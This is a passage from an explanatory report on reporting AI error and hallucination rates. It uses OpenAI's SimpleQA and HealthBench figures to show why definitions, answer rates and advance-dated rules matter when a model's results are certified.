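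A word such as "major" needs a definition that outsiders can apply. Abridge's definition, for example, is based on the harm most clinicians would expect. Clinicians may disagree about how it applies to particular errors, but a hospital can have its own staff regrade a sample and compare the results. A hospital can't check Pieces' 2023 announcement or OpenAI's figure for major errors in GPT-5 this way, because neither came with a definition.

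Reporting a low falsehood rate without an answer rate can make a weaker system look better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 31 percent for its smallest GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, and 40 percent for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. But the small model answered only 11 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 55 percent for the large one, and declined to answer 58 percent. When it answered, it was wrong 74 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the large model. OpenAI published the accuracy figures in the same table, so readers could work this out, but an advertisement that quoted only the hallucination rates would favour the wrong model for most users.

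Changing the rules after seeing the results is the most serious of these signs, but honest corrections can look similar. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, its health test, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. It recorded the date and the reason in a public change log, which is good practice, though the log doesn't list the old scores beside the new ones.

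A definition dated in advance, like the two for Larch, makes such changes visible. If a rule later proves unworkable, the assessor should publish the results under both the old and the new versions. Suppose a system with a 1 percent limit has a rate of 1.3 percent under the original rules, and 0.9 percent after the developer persuades the assessor to drop conditional claims. The system has still failed. If the new rule is better, the assessor can adopt it for the next certificate and test the system again on fresh responses.
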